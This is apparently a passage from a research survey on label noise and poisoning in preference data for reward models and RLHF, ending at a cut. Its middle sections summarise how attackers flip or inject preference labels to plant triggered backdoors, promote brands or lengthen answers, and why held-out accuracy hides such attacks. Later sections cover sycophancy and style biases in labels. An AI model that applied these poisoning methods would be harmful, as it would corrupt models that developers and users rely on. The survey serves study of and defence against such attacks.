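RIME, the method Cheng and colleagues propose for robot control, sorts labels by how surprising they are. Suppose the reward model's loss on clean labels is never above ρ. It then gives every correct answer a probability of at least e^(−ρ), so its loss on a reversed label must be at least

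−log(1 − e^(−ρ))

For ρ = 0.1, this is 2.35, which leaves a wide gap between the losses of clean and reversed labels. RIME keeps labels whose loss is below roughly this value, with a higher threshold early in training. It reverses labels to which the reward model gives a probability below 0.001 and ignores the rest. An untrained reward model would sort labels almost at random, so RIME first trains it to predict how novel each state is.

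Cheng and colleagues tested RIME on six tasks, with random errors in 10% to 30% of the preference labels. Averaged over the error rates, agents trained with RIME succeeded in 86% of attempts at a button-pressing task, compared with 50% for PEBBLE, the method RIME builds on. The two methods performed about equally on one running task. At the 30% error rate, Cheng and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with other defenses against label errors.

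| Method | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 22.0% | 8.6% |
| With label smoothing | 27.8% | 4.2% |
| With trimming of the highest losses | 74.1% | 37.6% |
| RIME | 80.0% | 58.5% |

The test favors methods that discard surprising labels. Apart from its mistakes, the simulated labeler always picks the better clip, so these methods never discard a genuine preference for the worse one. If labelers followed the Bradley-Terry model, they would sometimes prefer the worse clip. The loss on clean labels would then have no small upper bound, and RIME would drop or even reverse some correct labels.

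The same experiments roughly check the earlier formula for how many more labels are needed when some are randomly flipped. Under that formula, a 30% flip rate requires 2.25 times as many labels as a 20% rate. Cheng and colleagues varied the error rate with the number of labels fixed, and then doubled the number of labels.

| Task | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors | 30% errors, twice the labels |
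|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Quadruped (return) | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 |
| Button press (success) | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% | 80.0% |

Doubling the number of labels offset between 65% and 79% of the loss from the higher error rate. This is in line with a formula by which offsetting the whole loss would take slightly more than double the labels. The formula was not derived for neural networks or for RIME, and the results varied widely over only five runs, so the match could be partly luck. Still, one would expect this result if random mistakes mainly make labels less informative.

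With a shortsighted labeler, RIME scored 952 on the walking task, close to its 959 with a perfect labeler, while PEBBLE's score fell from 877 to 763. A shortsighted labeler has no set error rate, so these scores don't show whether its mistakes do more or less harm per wrong label than random ones.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with human labelers. Five students with no background in robotics labeled clips of a hopping robot, knowing only that it was supposed to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels disagreed with a reward function written by experts. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels, while PEBBLE did much worse.

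If those disagreements had been random flips, the 100 labels would be equivalent to only four clean ones under the formula. It seems more likely that many of the disagreements concerned close pairs, or that the experts' reward was an imperfect standard for a good backflip. Either way, a simulation with 40% random mistakes would have been a poor model of these students. Cheng and colleagues call for simulated noise that more closely resembles human error.

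### Reversed labels in language models

Chowdhury and colleagues tested robust DPO, whose loss cancels the effect of random label flips on average, on IMDb film reviews. GPT-2 Large, a small language model by current standards, wrote four continuations for the opening of each review, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They discarded pairs whose rewards differed by 0.1 or less and trained on 10,000 of the rest after flipping each label with 40% probability. The table shows the average reward of the final policies; training on clean labels gives 0.99.

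| Training | Ordinary loss | Conservative loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The corrected loss performed better under both kinds of training. However, the test matches the method's assumptions almost perfectly, because the only errors are independent flips at a single rate and there are no near-ties. The task is also easy. Robust DPO reached 0.99 after 200 steps of 16 labels each. At a 40% flip rate, those 3,200 labels are equivalent to about 128 clean ones, which was apparently enough for the policy to learn to write positive reviews.

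Some of the advantage under DPO may come from stronger training. At a flip rate of 40%, the correction adds 2 to the weight of every label, while ordinary DPO weights lie between 0 and 1. In a task where more positive output is always better, a policy that moves further from the reference model in the right direction earns more reward. The reported scores do not compare policies at the same distance from the reference, so they do not separate this effect from that of removing noise.

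Chowdhury and colleagues added no noise to Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues and had no true reward for them. They tried assumed flip rates from 10% to 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy on held-out labels. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. This suggests that the corrected loss can help on real data. The best accuracy at 10% does not show that 10% of the labels are wrong, because the held-out labels come from the same labelers and share their errors.

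Bukharin and colleagues ran a similar test with R³M on the same dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Against the starting model, DPO with R³M won 64.1% of comparisons on dialogue and 62.1% on summaries, while ordinary DPO won 59.9% and 57.7%. With 800 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 1.7 points on each figure. When they also reversed labels at random, R³M still outperformed ordinary DPO.

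Without added noise, R³M gave a positive offset to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Bukharin and colleagues take this as a sign that the summary labels are noisier, and they found that the language model Claude 3 agreed less often with labels that had offsets. But honest minority votes can also get offsets, and the number of offsets depends on λ, so the two percentages don't estimate how many labels are wrong.

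### Ratings that shift without changing the winner

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of corruption on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B. It uses ratings from human labelers in the HelpSteer2 dataset, which record which of two answers a labeler prefers and how strongly, from −3 (much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). The reward model learns cut-off points that divide the reward gap between two answers into seven ranges, one for each rating.

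They corrupted between 25% and 100% of the ratings in two ways. Random noise replaces a rating with one of the seven levels, chosen uniformly. The other kind, which they call systematic shift noise, moves a rating one level up or down with equal probability, without leaving the scale. They scored the reward models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, where guessing scores about 0.5.

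| Ratings corrupted | Winners reversed by random noise | Score, random noise | Score, shift noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 0.804 | 0.828 |
| 50% | 21% | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| 75% | 32% | 0.722 | 0.808 |
| 100% | 43% | 0.532 | 0.846 |

The second column follows from the design, because when one answer was originally better, three of the seven possible random ratings rank the other answer higher and one is a tie.

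Shift noise never reverses the winner. It moves each rating by one point, so +2 becomes +1 or +3, and +1 can fall only to 0. It can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it does so equally often in both directions. This explains how the model could score 0.846 with every rating corrupted.

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the learned cut-offs absorb systematic biases. Their experiment does not test this for systematic bias as the term is used here, because the shifts have no consistent direction. If labelers instead always moved the rating one level toward the longer answer, ties would become preferences for the longer answer, and slight preferences for the shorter answer would become ties. A shift of two levels would turn those slight preferences into preferences for the longer answer. The cut-offs could not absorb either shift, because they are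 the same for every pair, whichever answer is longer. The reward model would have to fit the shift by giving longer answers higher scores.

The two columns of scores compare corruption that changes winners with corruption that does not, so they do not show that random errors are worse than structured ones. A fair comparison would change the winner in the same number of pairs for both kinds of error, once at random and once always in favor of the longer answer.

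Small differences in the table also mean little. Under shift noise, the score was 0.038 lower with 75% of the ratings corrupted than with 100%, probably because of variation between training runs. The drop from 0.843 to 0.804 under 25% random noise is about the same size, and that much random noise made no difference on a second benchmark, RM-Bench. The decline at higher rates is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

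### Accurate rewards that produce bad policies

Benchmark accuracy does not show how a policy trained on the learned reward will behave. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with three simulated robot arms. They labeled 52,326 pairs of trajectories by the true reward and gave the reward model all the information needed to determine that reward. They then compared policies trained on the learned reward with policies trained on the true one.

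| Task | Accuracy on new labels | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. Reinforcement learning had found behavior that scored highly on the learned reward, so the failures came from the learned reward itself.

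The feeding task shows how an accurate model can produce the wrong behavior. In nearly all the training examples, the spoon approached the person's mouth from the front. On that side, the spoon's distance from the mouth is almost the same as its position along the front-to-back axis, but behind the mouth that position becomes negative. The model learned to reward lower values of this position, so the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head. Pairs drawn from the training examples were unlikely to reveal the mistake, because few of them showed the spoon behind the head.

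For the reaching task, Tien and colleagues removed input features that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speed. This improved performance greatly, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of such features they left in. Accuracy on held-out labels was a poor predictor of policy quality throughout, and some models with more than 99% accuracy still produced bad policies.

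They also report that noise in the preferences can make these failures worse. This may be partly because few comparisons distinguish the right feature from the wrong one. Suppose the two features agree on 980 of 1,000 pairs. With clean labels, all 20 remaining pairs favor the right feature. If each label has a 40% chance of being reversed, there is a 24% chance that at least half of the 20 favor the wrong one. A model that uses the wrong feature would still rank 98% of similar pairs correctly.

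## Experiments with poisoned preference data

In data poisoning, someone changes part of a training set to make the trained model behave as they want. Unlike the programmed labelers of the last section, a poisoner chooses errors for their effect on the model. Some experiments on preference data reverse existing labels, and others add new comparisons with outputs written for the attack. Some attacks also plant a backdoor, an unwanted behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a short phrase.

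### Random and targeted flips at the same rate

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared reversing some preference labels at random with reversing those on the pairs that most strongly favored safe answers. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, both based on Llama-3.2, on about 102,000 comparisons from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They then retrained the models with each kind of reversal. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench.

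| Model | Labels reversed | Safety, random | Safety, targeted | Chat, random | Chat, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 1B | 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1B | 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |
| 3B | None | 94.9 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| 3B | 0.5% | 94.7 | 86.9 | 90.2 | 90.8 |
| 3B | 5% | 93.9 | 75.1 | 84.6 | 90.5 |

About 510 targeted flips lowered the smaller model's safety score by 9 points, while ten times as many random flips had no measurable effect on it. The earlier formula for random flips predicts a small effect, since a 5% flip rate raises the number of labels needed by only 23%. Chat scores, however, fell by about 5 points under 5% random flips, perhaps because safety datasets contain few comparisons from which a model can learn about ordinary chat.

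Choosing pairs by their reward gap was a cruder attack. At a 5% poisoning rate, it lowered the smaller model's safety score to 77.7 and its chat score to 57.5, which a developer would notice at once. These scores are for reward models only, and Shi and colleagues did not report on policies trained with them.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) had earlier tested an attack's effect on the language model itself in *RLHFPoison*. They reversed 5% of the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 330,000 entries, and trained LLaMA-7B on the altered labels to make its answers longer. Longer answers cost more when a service charges by the token (a word or part of a word).

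| | Clean labels | Random flips toward length | Selected flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63 | 74 | 86 |
| Answers longer than the clean model's | – | 57% | 73% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety labels | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% |

Wang and colleagues drew the flips in the middle column at random, but only from pairs in which labelers had preferred the shorter answer. Unlike random flip noise, every flip therefore favored length. Flips drawn from all pairs would probably have lengthened the answers less. In the same column, the share of harmful answers nearly doubled while the reward model's accuracy changed by at most a tenth of a point, so stable accuracy is not good evidence that a model is still safe.

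When Wang and colleagues reversed 5% of the preference labels to favor answers with exclamation marks, the share of the model's answers containing them rose from 1.7% to 76.3%.

### What the 0.3% figure measures

In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that poisoning 0.3% of preference labels can give an attack a 100% success rate, in what they call their most extreme case. Later papers often repeat this figure. They trained a LLaMA-7B reward model on the harmlessness labels of a 30,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, so 0.3% is about 90 labels. The attacker wanted to promote the response that the clean reward model scored lowest. Success means that the poisoned model scores this response at least as high as the others in the dataset.

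The result depends heavily on the dataset. Wu and colleagues explain that many of its comparisons contain identical responses, so an attacker can find many labels relevant to the target. They ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost, but repeated the others five times. The 0.3% figure is a sound measure of how few labels an attacker must corrupt to promote one response in repetitive data, but it does not mean that corrupting 0.3% of labels can give a chatbot any behavior the attacker likes.

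The attack carried over to a trained policy, though the reported attacks flipped a larger share of labels. Without an attack, the policy chose a randomly selected target response less than 1% of the time. This rose to 93% with 1% of labels flipped and 99% with 5% flipped. The reward model's accuracy on test labels hardly changed. The main experiments include no random flips for comparison, but by the earlier formula, randomly flipping 0.3% of labels would raise the number of labels needed by only about 1%.

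Attacks on other tasks required flipping more labels. In product recommendation, flipping 1% of labels gave a success rate of 60% to 70%, and flipping 5% gave 100%. With a linear reward model on the same data, the attack needed twice as much corruption to always succeed. In two of three simulated robot tasks, attempts to promote a target succeeded only slightly more than half the time with 10% of labels flipped.

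### Injected comparisons and hidden triggers

An attacker who can add comparisons can introduce content that is rare in the clean data. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a language model mention one of six companies or groups, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a chosen positive or negative tone. They added 3,500 comparisons to the 349,000 in Stanford Human Preferences (1%) and 2,000 to a 44,000-comparison subset of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-harmless dialogues (4.6%). They also used some of the new answers in the supervised training that precedes RLHF. The reward model was FLAN-T5 XL (3 billion parameters), and the language model was FLAN-T5 XXL (11 billion).

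| Dataset | Accuracy on ordinary pairs, clean and poisoned | Wanted answer beats the original preferred answer, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 71.8% and 71.8% | 22% and 88% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 72.6% and 72.7% | 65% and 90% |

The language model then went through three rounds of best-of-N training, in which it learns from whichever of its own 32 sampled answers the reward model scores highest. Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the rate of targeted mentions trended upward and reached at least 10% of test prompts, and 18 of 24 attacks met this criterion. In the attacks that promoted positive mentions, all six targets on HH-RLHF and four of six on the other dataset appeared in the answers to at least 95% of prompts, including irrelevant ones. Negative mentions were harder to produce, and in five cases the rate stayed at or below 3%.

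Best-of-N training amplified the effect only when the model already showed it. The attack always worked if the model gave the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of samples before the first round. With one exception, it failed if the reward model scored the wanted answer above the original less than 82.8% of the time.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained with DPO. One attack altered 3% of the HH-RLHF dataset to make models mention a brand or political subject when a prompt ended with a common short question. Averaged over four such targets, the attack raised the rate of mentions by 82 percentage points in Qwen-1.5-14b and by less than 1 point in Yi-1.5-9b. Without the trigger question, most models' rates stayed within 2 points of a clean model's. With it, answers could also become less helpful. The clean Qwen-1.5-14b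 beat the dataset's preferred answers on helpfulness 58% of the time, compared with 26% to 51% for the poisoned versions.

Larger models were not reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the average effect was 8 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion. In some cases, the choice of trigger mattered more than model size. Changing only the trigger, with the same target and share of poisoned data, moved the effect on Llama-3-8b from 6 points to 97. The share of poisoned data alone is therefore a poor measure of an attack's strength.

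A second attack reversed labels on 5% of UltraFeedback to lower one quality of the answers when the trigger was present. Helpfulness, as rated by an automatic scorer, fell by 21 to 58 points depending on the model, while honesty fell by at most 12. Backdoors could also spread to triggers that never appeared in training. When the poisoned examples gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, Llama-3-8b's helpfulness rating was about 63 for 2020 to 2023, 27 for the two poisoned years, 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027.

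Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rises roughly linearly with the share. At low shares, their fitted lines do not support their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially alter behavior. For Qwen-1.5-14b and Tesla, the line is log f = 154r − 7.36, where f is the mention rate and r is the poisoned share. If the logarithm is natural, poisoning 0.1% of the data raises the rate by only 17%, from 0.064% to 0.074%, and poisoning 1% raises it to 0.3%. The line is also unreliable at higher shares, since at 3% it gives about 6.5%, a tenth of the increase measured in the main experiment.

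Random label flips are not a natural comparison for either injection study, because reversing ordinary labels would not add brand names to the data. Both studies use clean models as the baseline instead.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) trained two models with DPO on HH-RLHF with 10% poisoned pairs. The trigger was the topic of AI, and the attack aimed to make the models take a negative stance toward it. Training made the attack more successful on held-out prompts for both models, and both still improved on the ordinary HH benchmark. However, the preference carried over only partially to their generated text. A model can learn to give the poisoned answer a higher probability than the other answer in the pair without giving it a high probability overall.

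### Why accuracy on held-out labels stays high

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons held out from the same dataset, and few of those comparisons involve the behavior an attacker wants. Suppose a model ranks 70% of 10,000 held-out pairs correctly, and 50 of the pairs involve the attacker's product. If poisoning makes the model wrong on all 50, its accuracy falls from 70% to 69.65%. The standard error with 10,000 pairs is 0.46 points, so the developer could not tell the drop from chance.

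If the developer splits off the held-out data after the poisoning, the poisoned model can even score higher than a clean one. Suppose 5% of the held-out labels are also poisoned and the model predicts all of them. If it is 70% accurate on the rest, its measured accuracy is 71.5%.

Wu and colleagues argue that honest disagreement can also hide an attack, because people disagree about preferences so often that a loss of more than 10 points of accuracy need not make a dataset look suspicious. This may overstate how easily an attack would go unnoticed, since a developer with an earlier clean model could compare the two models' accuracy. In the experiments above, however, the attacks rarely lowered accuracy enough to need disagreement as an explanation.

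As in the robot-arm experiments, policy training can exploit errors in the learned reward that barely affect its accuracy. To test for a behavior that an attacker has targeted, the developer needs comparisons involving that behavior, which are difficult to choose without knowing what the attacker wants.

### A number of examples or a share of the data

Theoretical and experimental results seem to conflict on whether poisoning requires a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of examples. Collecting more clean comparisons makes an attack harder only if it requires a fixed share.

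Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study an attacker who adds comparisons to a clean dataset until the learned policy is within a chosen distance of a target policy. They assume linear rewards or log-linear policies, and an attacker who knows everything about the task and can write a pair of answers with any feature difference. Their bounds on the number of added pairs depend on the size of the clean dataset for both RLHF and DPO.

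This is because the effects of the clean and added labels must cancel at the target policy, as in the earlier calculation of the minimum number of flips. In that example, 8,000 of 10,000 clean comparisons favored a concise answer over a padded one. To make the padded answer win by the same margin, an attacker would need to add 30,000 comparisons favoring it, so that it wins 32,000 out of 40,000. With 100,000 clean comparisons split the same way, the attacker would need to add 300,000.

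Writing better pairs hardly helps. If the target policy's reward gap on an added pair is x, the pair contributes

x / (1 + e^x)

to the total pull along the target weights. This never exceeds 0.28, because a pair that fits the target very well is unsurprising and barely pushes. The clean labels pull the other way with a total of 1.39 × 6,000, or about 8,300, so even an attacker with ideal pairs needs about 29,900 of them. Nika and colleagues also find that, as the target moves further from the reference policy, DPO tends more strongly than RLHF to stay near the reference under attack.

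A 2025 pretraining study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size tested produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the larger models trained on more clean text.

The two results are compatible because the clean data counteract one attack much more than the other. To force a whole policy, an attacker has to outweigh all the clean labels that conflict with it, and their number grows with the dataset. A new trigger phrase does not occur in the clean data, so no clean label counteracts the backdoor. Suppose a linear reward model has one feature that is active only when the trigger and the wanted behavior appear together, and training adds a penalty of w²/2 on that feature's weight w to the total loss. Then 64 poisoned pairs are enough to raise w to 3, whether the dataset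 has 10,000 clean comparisons or 10 million.

Even in this model, the attacker needs a fixed share of the labels again if the developer applies the penalty to the average loss instead of the total, because the penalty's strength relative to each label then grows with the dataset. The pretraining study trained neural networks to predict text, and the theory covers linear models fitted to preferences, so neither settles what happens when a large language model learns from preference labels.

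The preference experiments above also do not settle whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or on their share of the dataset. Fu and colleagues varied the share within a dataset of fixed size, so the number changed in proportion. Baumgärtner and colleagues used datasets of different sizes, but these also differed in content and in the number of poisoned pairs added. A direct test would keep the number of poisoned pairs fixed while the clean dataset grows. For an attack without a trigger, such as promoting Coca Cola, both number and share may matter, because a larger clean dataset would contain more comparisons that mention the brand. It is also unclear how far these results apply to the largest current models. Wang and colleagues lacked the resources to train models above 13 billion parameters.

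### Defenses and what the attackers knew

The simplest defenses remove labels that look wrong. Wu and colleagues tested one method that removes statistical outliers and another that trains a model, discards the labels with the highest loss and trains again. They also tested ALIBI, which randomizes labels with a privacy technique and then corrects for the added noise. Fu and colleagues compared training losses instead, using an attack that lowers helpfulness or harmlessness when a trigger is present.

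| Attack | Defense | Attack's effect without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answers (5% of labels flipped) | Removing the 5% of labels with the highest loss | 73% of answers longer | 65% longer |
| Promoting one response (0.3%) | Outlier removal, loss filter or ALIBI | About 100% success | Nearly 100% |
| Promoting one product (10%) | ALIBI | 100% success | About 60% |
| Lower quality after a trigger | Robust DPO in place of DPO | Score falls by 30.0 points | Falls by 28.6 |
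| Lower quality after a trigger | IPO in place of DPO | Score falls by 30.0 points | Falls by 22.7 |

In the experiment on longer answers, removing high-loss labels raised the share of harmful answers from 9.9% to 12.0%. Like trimming, this filter misses flipped labels that are consistent with one another, because the model learns them.

Robust DPO, which was designed for randomly flipped labels, made almost no difference here. Nearly all the labels on prompts with the trigger are poisoned, so the extra weight it gives every label also strengthens the attack. IPO, which aims for a fixed reward gap instead of an ever larger one, did somewhat better. But the poisoned IPO model also diverged more from its clean counterpart on prompts without the trigger, so IPO contained the damage less well.

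Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest drawing the reward model's data and the supervised training data from different sources. To approximate this, they used a clean reward model to select among answers from the poisoned language model. It selected few answers with the mentions the attacker wanted in the early stages, but did select such answers once they made up most of those available. They did not retrain the language model on the selected answers, so the long-run effect of separating the sources is uncertain.

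Shi and colleagues used their ranking of pairs to clean data as well as to poison it. Removing the 4% of pairs that contributed least to safety raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. These gains show that the method can find unhelpful pairs, but because the data was the original, unpoisoned set, they don't show whether it can stop an attacker.

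All of these tests used attacks that were strong against ordinary training, and none let the attacker adapt to the defense. Some defenses also used information that would be unavailable in practice. The loss filter of Wu and colleagues removed 1.5 times the true number of flipped labels, which requires knowing that number. The Trim-K experiments had the same limitation. Because these conditions favored the defenses, the failures are more informative than the successes.

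Wang and colleagues give the attacker an advantage by assuming access to the entire preference dataset, whereas a hostile annotator sees only the comparisons assigned to them. Even so, a few annotators could control a large share of the data. Wu and colleagues note that 70 people produced the roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs in the full safety dataset, so four of them could poison nearly 6%. Wu and colleagues recommend using many annotators, giving each a small part of the data, and deciding each comparison by majority vote over several labels. If 6% of annotators are hostile and each comparison goes to five randomly chosen people, hostile annotators form a majority on about 0.2% of comparisons, and they cannot choose which ones.

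## Systematic error in human labels and user votes

The poisoning experiments started from labels that the researchers treated as clean. Ordinary labels also contain unplanned errors, some of which are biased in one direction. These errors are harder to measure than planted ones because no one knows the true reward behind a person's choice.

### How often labelers agree

Developers often judge label quality by how often two people agree on the same comparison. Three OpenAI papers report these agreement rates. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had people pick the best of four texts, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had them compare pairs of summaries, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) covered the much broader range of requests used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Reward-Robust RLHF in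 LLMs* (2024) compared trained in-house annotators with members of the public on 209 pairs and allowed ties.

| Task | People compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Best of four, sentiment or summaries (2019) | Researchers with each other | about 60% |
| Best of four, sentiment (2019) | Researchers with labelers | 38% |
| Best of four, summaries (2019) | Researchers with labelers | 46% |
| Two summaries (2020) | Labelers with each other | 72% |
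| Two summaries (2020) | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Two summaries (2020) | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| InstructGPT answers (2022) | Labelers who produced the training data | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT answers (2022) | Labelers who did not | 77.3% |
| Two answers or a tie (2024) | In-house annotators with the public | 70% |

Random choices would agree 25% of the time when there are four texts and 50% when there are two. In the last row, the two groups gave opposite answers on only 4.5% of the pairs; in the other mismatches, one group called a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, two datasets with several labels per pair. A kappa of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

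Developers select labelers partly for agreement with researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) recounts that OpenAI applied a soft cutoff to applicants for InstructGPT labeling who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. This screening cannot explain the rates in the table, since the labelers with 77.3% agreement took no screening test, but it makes labelers more likely to share any leanings the researchers have.

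None of these figures is an error rate. If labelers choose independently and all pairs are equally clear, an agreement rate of 72.6% means that 84% of them pick the more popular answer. The other 16% could be making mistakes, holding a minority view or varying at random as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Agreement would also be 72.6% if everyone gave the same answer on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest.

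In the summarization data, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If the disagreement came only from toss-ups, voting would not have helped. If labelers varied independently around a common answer and all pairs were equally clear, voting should have raised agreement to about 78%. The observed figure is close to that, so much of the variation seems to average out. This test cannot detect biases that labelers and researchers share, because voting preserves them.

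Researchers comparing summaries agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest. Agreement reached about 95% when they discussed the comparisons first. Discussion may have brought out details that someone had overlooked, or the researchers may have persuaded each other.

People also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues looked at pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and counted scores at least 15 points apart as conflicting. The typical annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in the PluriHarms dataset. Some of the differences may be deliberate, since the prompts were not identical.

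### Agreement with the user's view

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran the first large study of whether preference labels reward agreement with the user. They sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two responses on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and whether a response matched the user's views. A Bayesian logistic regression then estimated each feature's effect on the label with the others held fixed. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out labels, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

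Matching the user's views was consistently one of the most predictive features, though not always the top one. The effect was moderate, since no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24. Truthfulness also raised a response's probability of winning.

Labelers can prefer responses that agree with the user without making an error. If users are right 80% of the time, labelers who care only about truth will choose the agreeing response over the correcting one 80% of the time. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 266 known misconceptions. A user stated each misconception, and two responses followed, one explaining why it was wrong and the other arguing convincingly that it was right. Five crowdworkers without internet access compared each pair of responses. They tended to prefer the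 correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

This was a stress test, since the agreeing responses were the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a preference model. The crowdworkers were also judging replies to someone else, so they may have chosen the agreeing responses because a good argument fooled them or because they shared the misconception, rather than because they enjoyed being agreed with. The preference model used to train Claude 2 chose the agreeing response over an explained correction in 45% of the hardest cases. It chose the agreeing response over an unexplained correction 95% of the time, but part of that preference may be for detail.

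A later study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), separates cases by whether the user was right. It sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three datasets and kept those in which the user made a claim. A language model rated how far each response agreed with the user and whether the claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the model matched the human majority 92% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate.

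| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Preferred response agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference on valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Most often, the two responses agreed with the user equally. When they differed, the more agreeable one won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of that preference was for agreement with valid claims, where agreeing is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple explanation that annotators generally like flattery. They add that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model that agreement is rewarded, and the model might then agree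 with false claims too.

These are raw differences and, unlike the regression, do not control for other qualities of the responses. They also vary with how the labels were collected. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own prompts, HH-RLHF crowdworkers judged as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment drew annotators from five countries to capture diverse values. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels favor agreement more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because that person may share the misconception. Chatbot Arena's figure of +23.4 fits this conjecture, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and models, so comparing them does not test it.

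### Length, style and vagueness

Longer responses tend to win in preference data, but they may also contain more useful information. To isolate the effect of features like length, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite responses to be longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then rewrote each altered response back to a plain one, so that both responses in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Four reward models and three language models acting as judges also scored the pairs.

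The models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and the list version 89.5% of the time. The reward models conflicted with the human majority least often on lists, in about 15% of pairs, because people liked lists too. On jargon and vagueness, they conflicted with the majority more than half the time. The reward models chose the flattering version about as often as the human judges did, around 50% of the time, but the language-model judges chose it 75% to 85% of the time.

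Over all five features, the models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Part of this is ordinary disagreement between people, since at the InstructGPT labelers' agreement rate, a fourth person would conflict with the majority of three others about 21% of the time. With 100 pairs per feature, each human figure also has a sampling error of up to 5 points.

Correlations are a clearer sign that the models' preferences differ from people's. On the rewritten pairs, the features' average correlation was slightly negative with human choices (−0.12) and positive with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

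The training data account for some of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, labelers chose the response with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response had a list. For jargon, the share was 54.4%. Taken at face value, these shares imply reward gaps of 0.64 and 0.18. But a response with technical terms may have won because it was more accurate. A reward model that rewards the jargon instead of the accuracy makes the same kind of mistake as the robot that learned to move its spoon toward the back of a person's head. A biased reward model is therefore weak evidence that its labelers had the same bias.

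### How a tilt in the labels changes behavior

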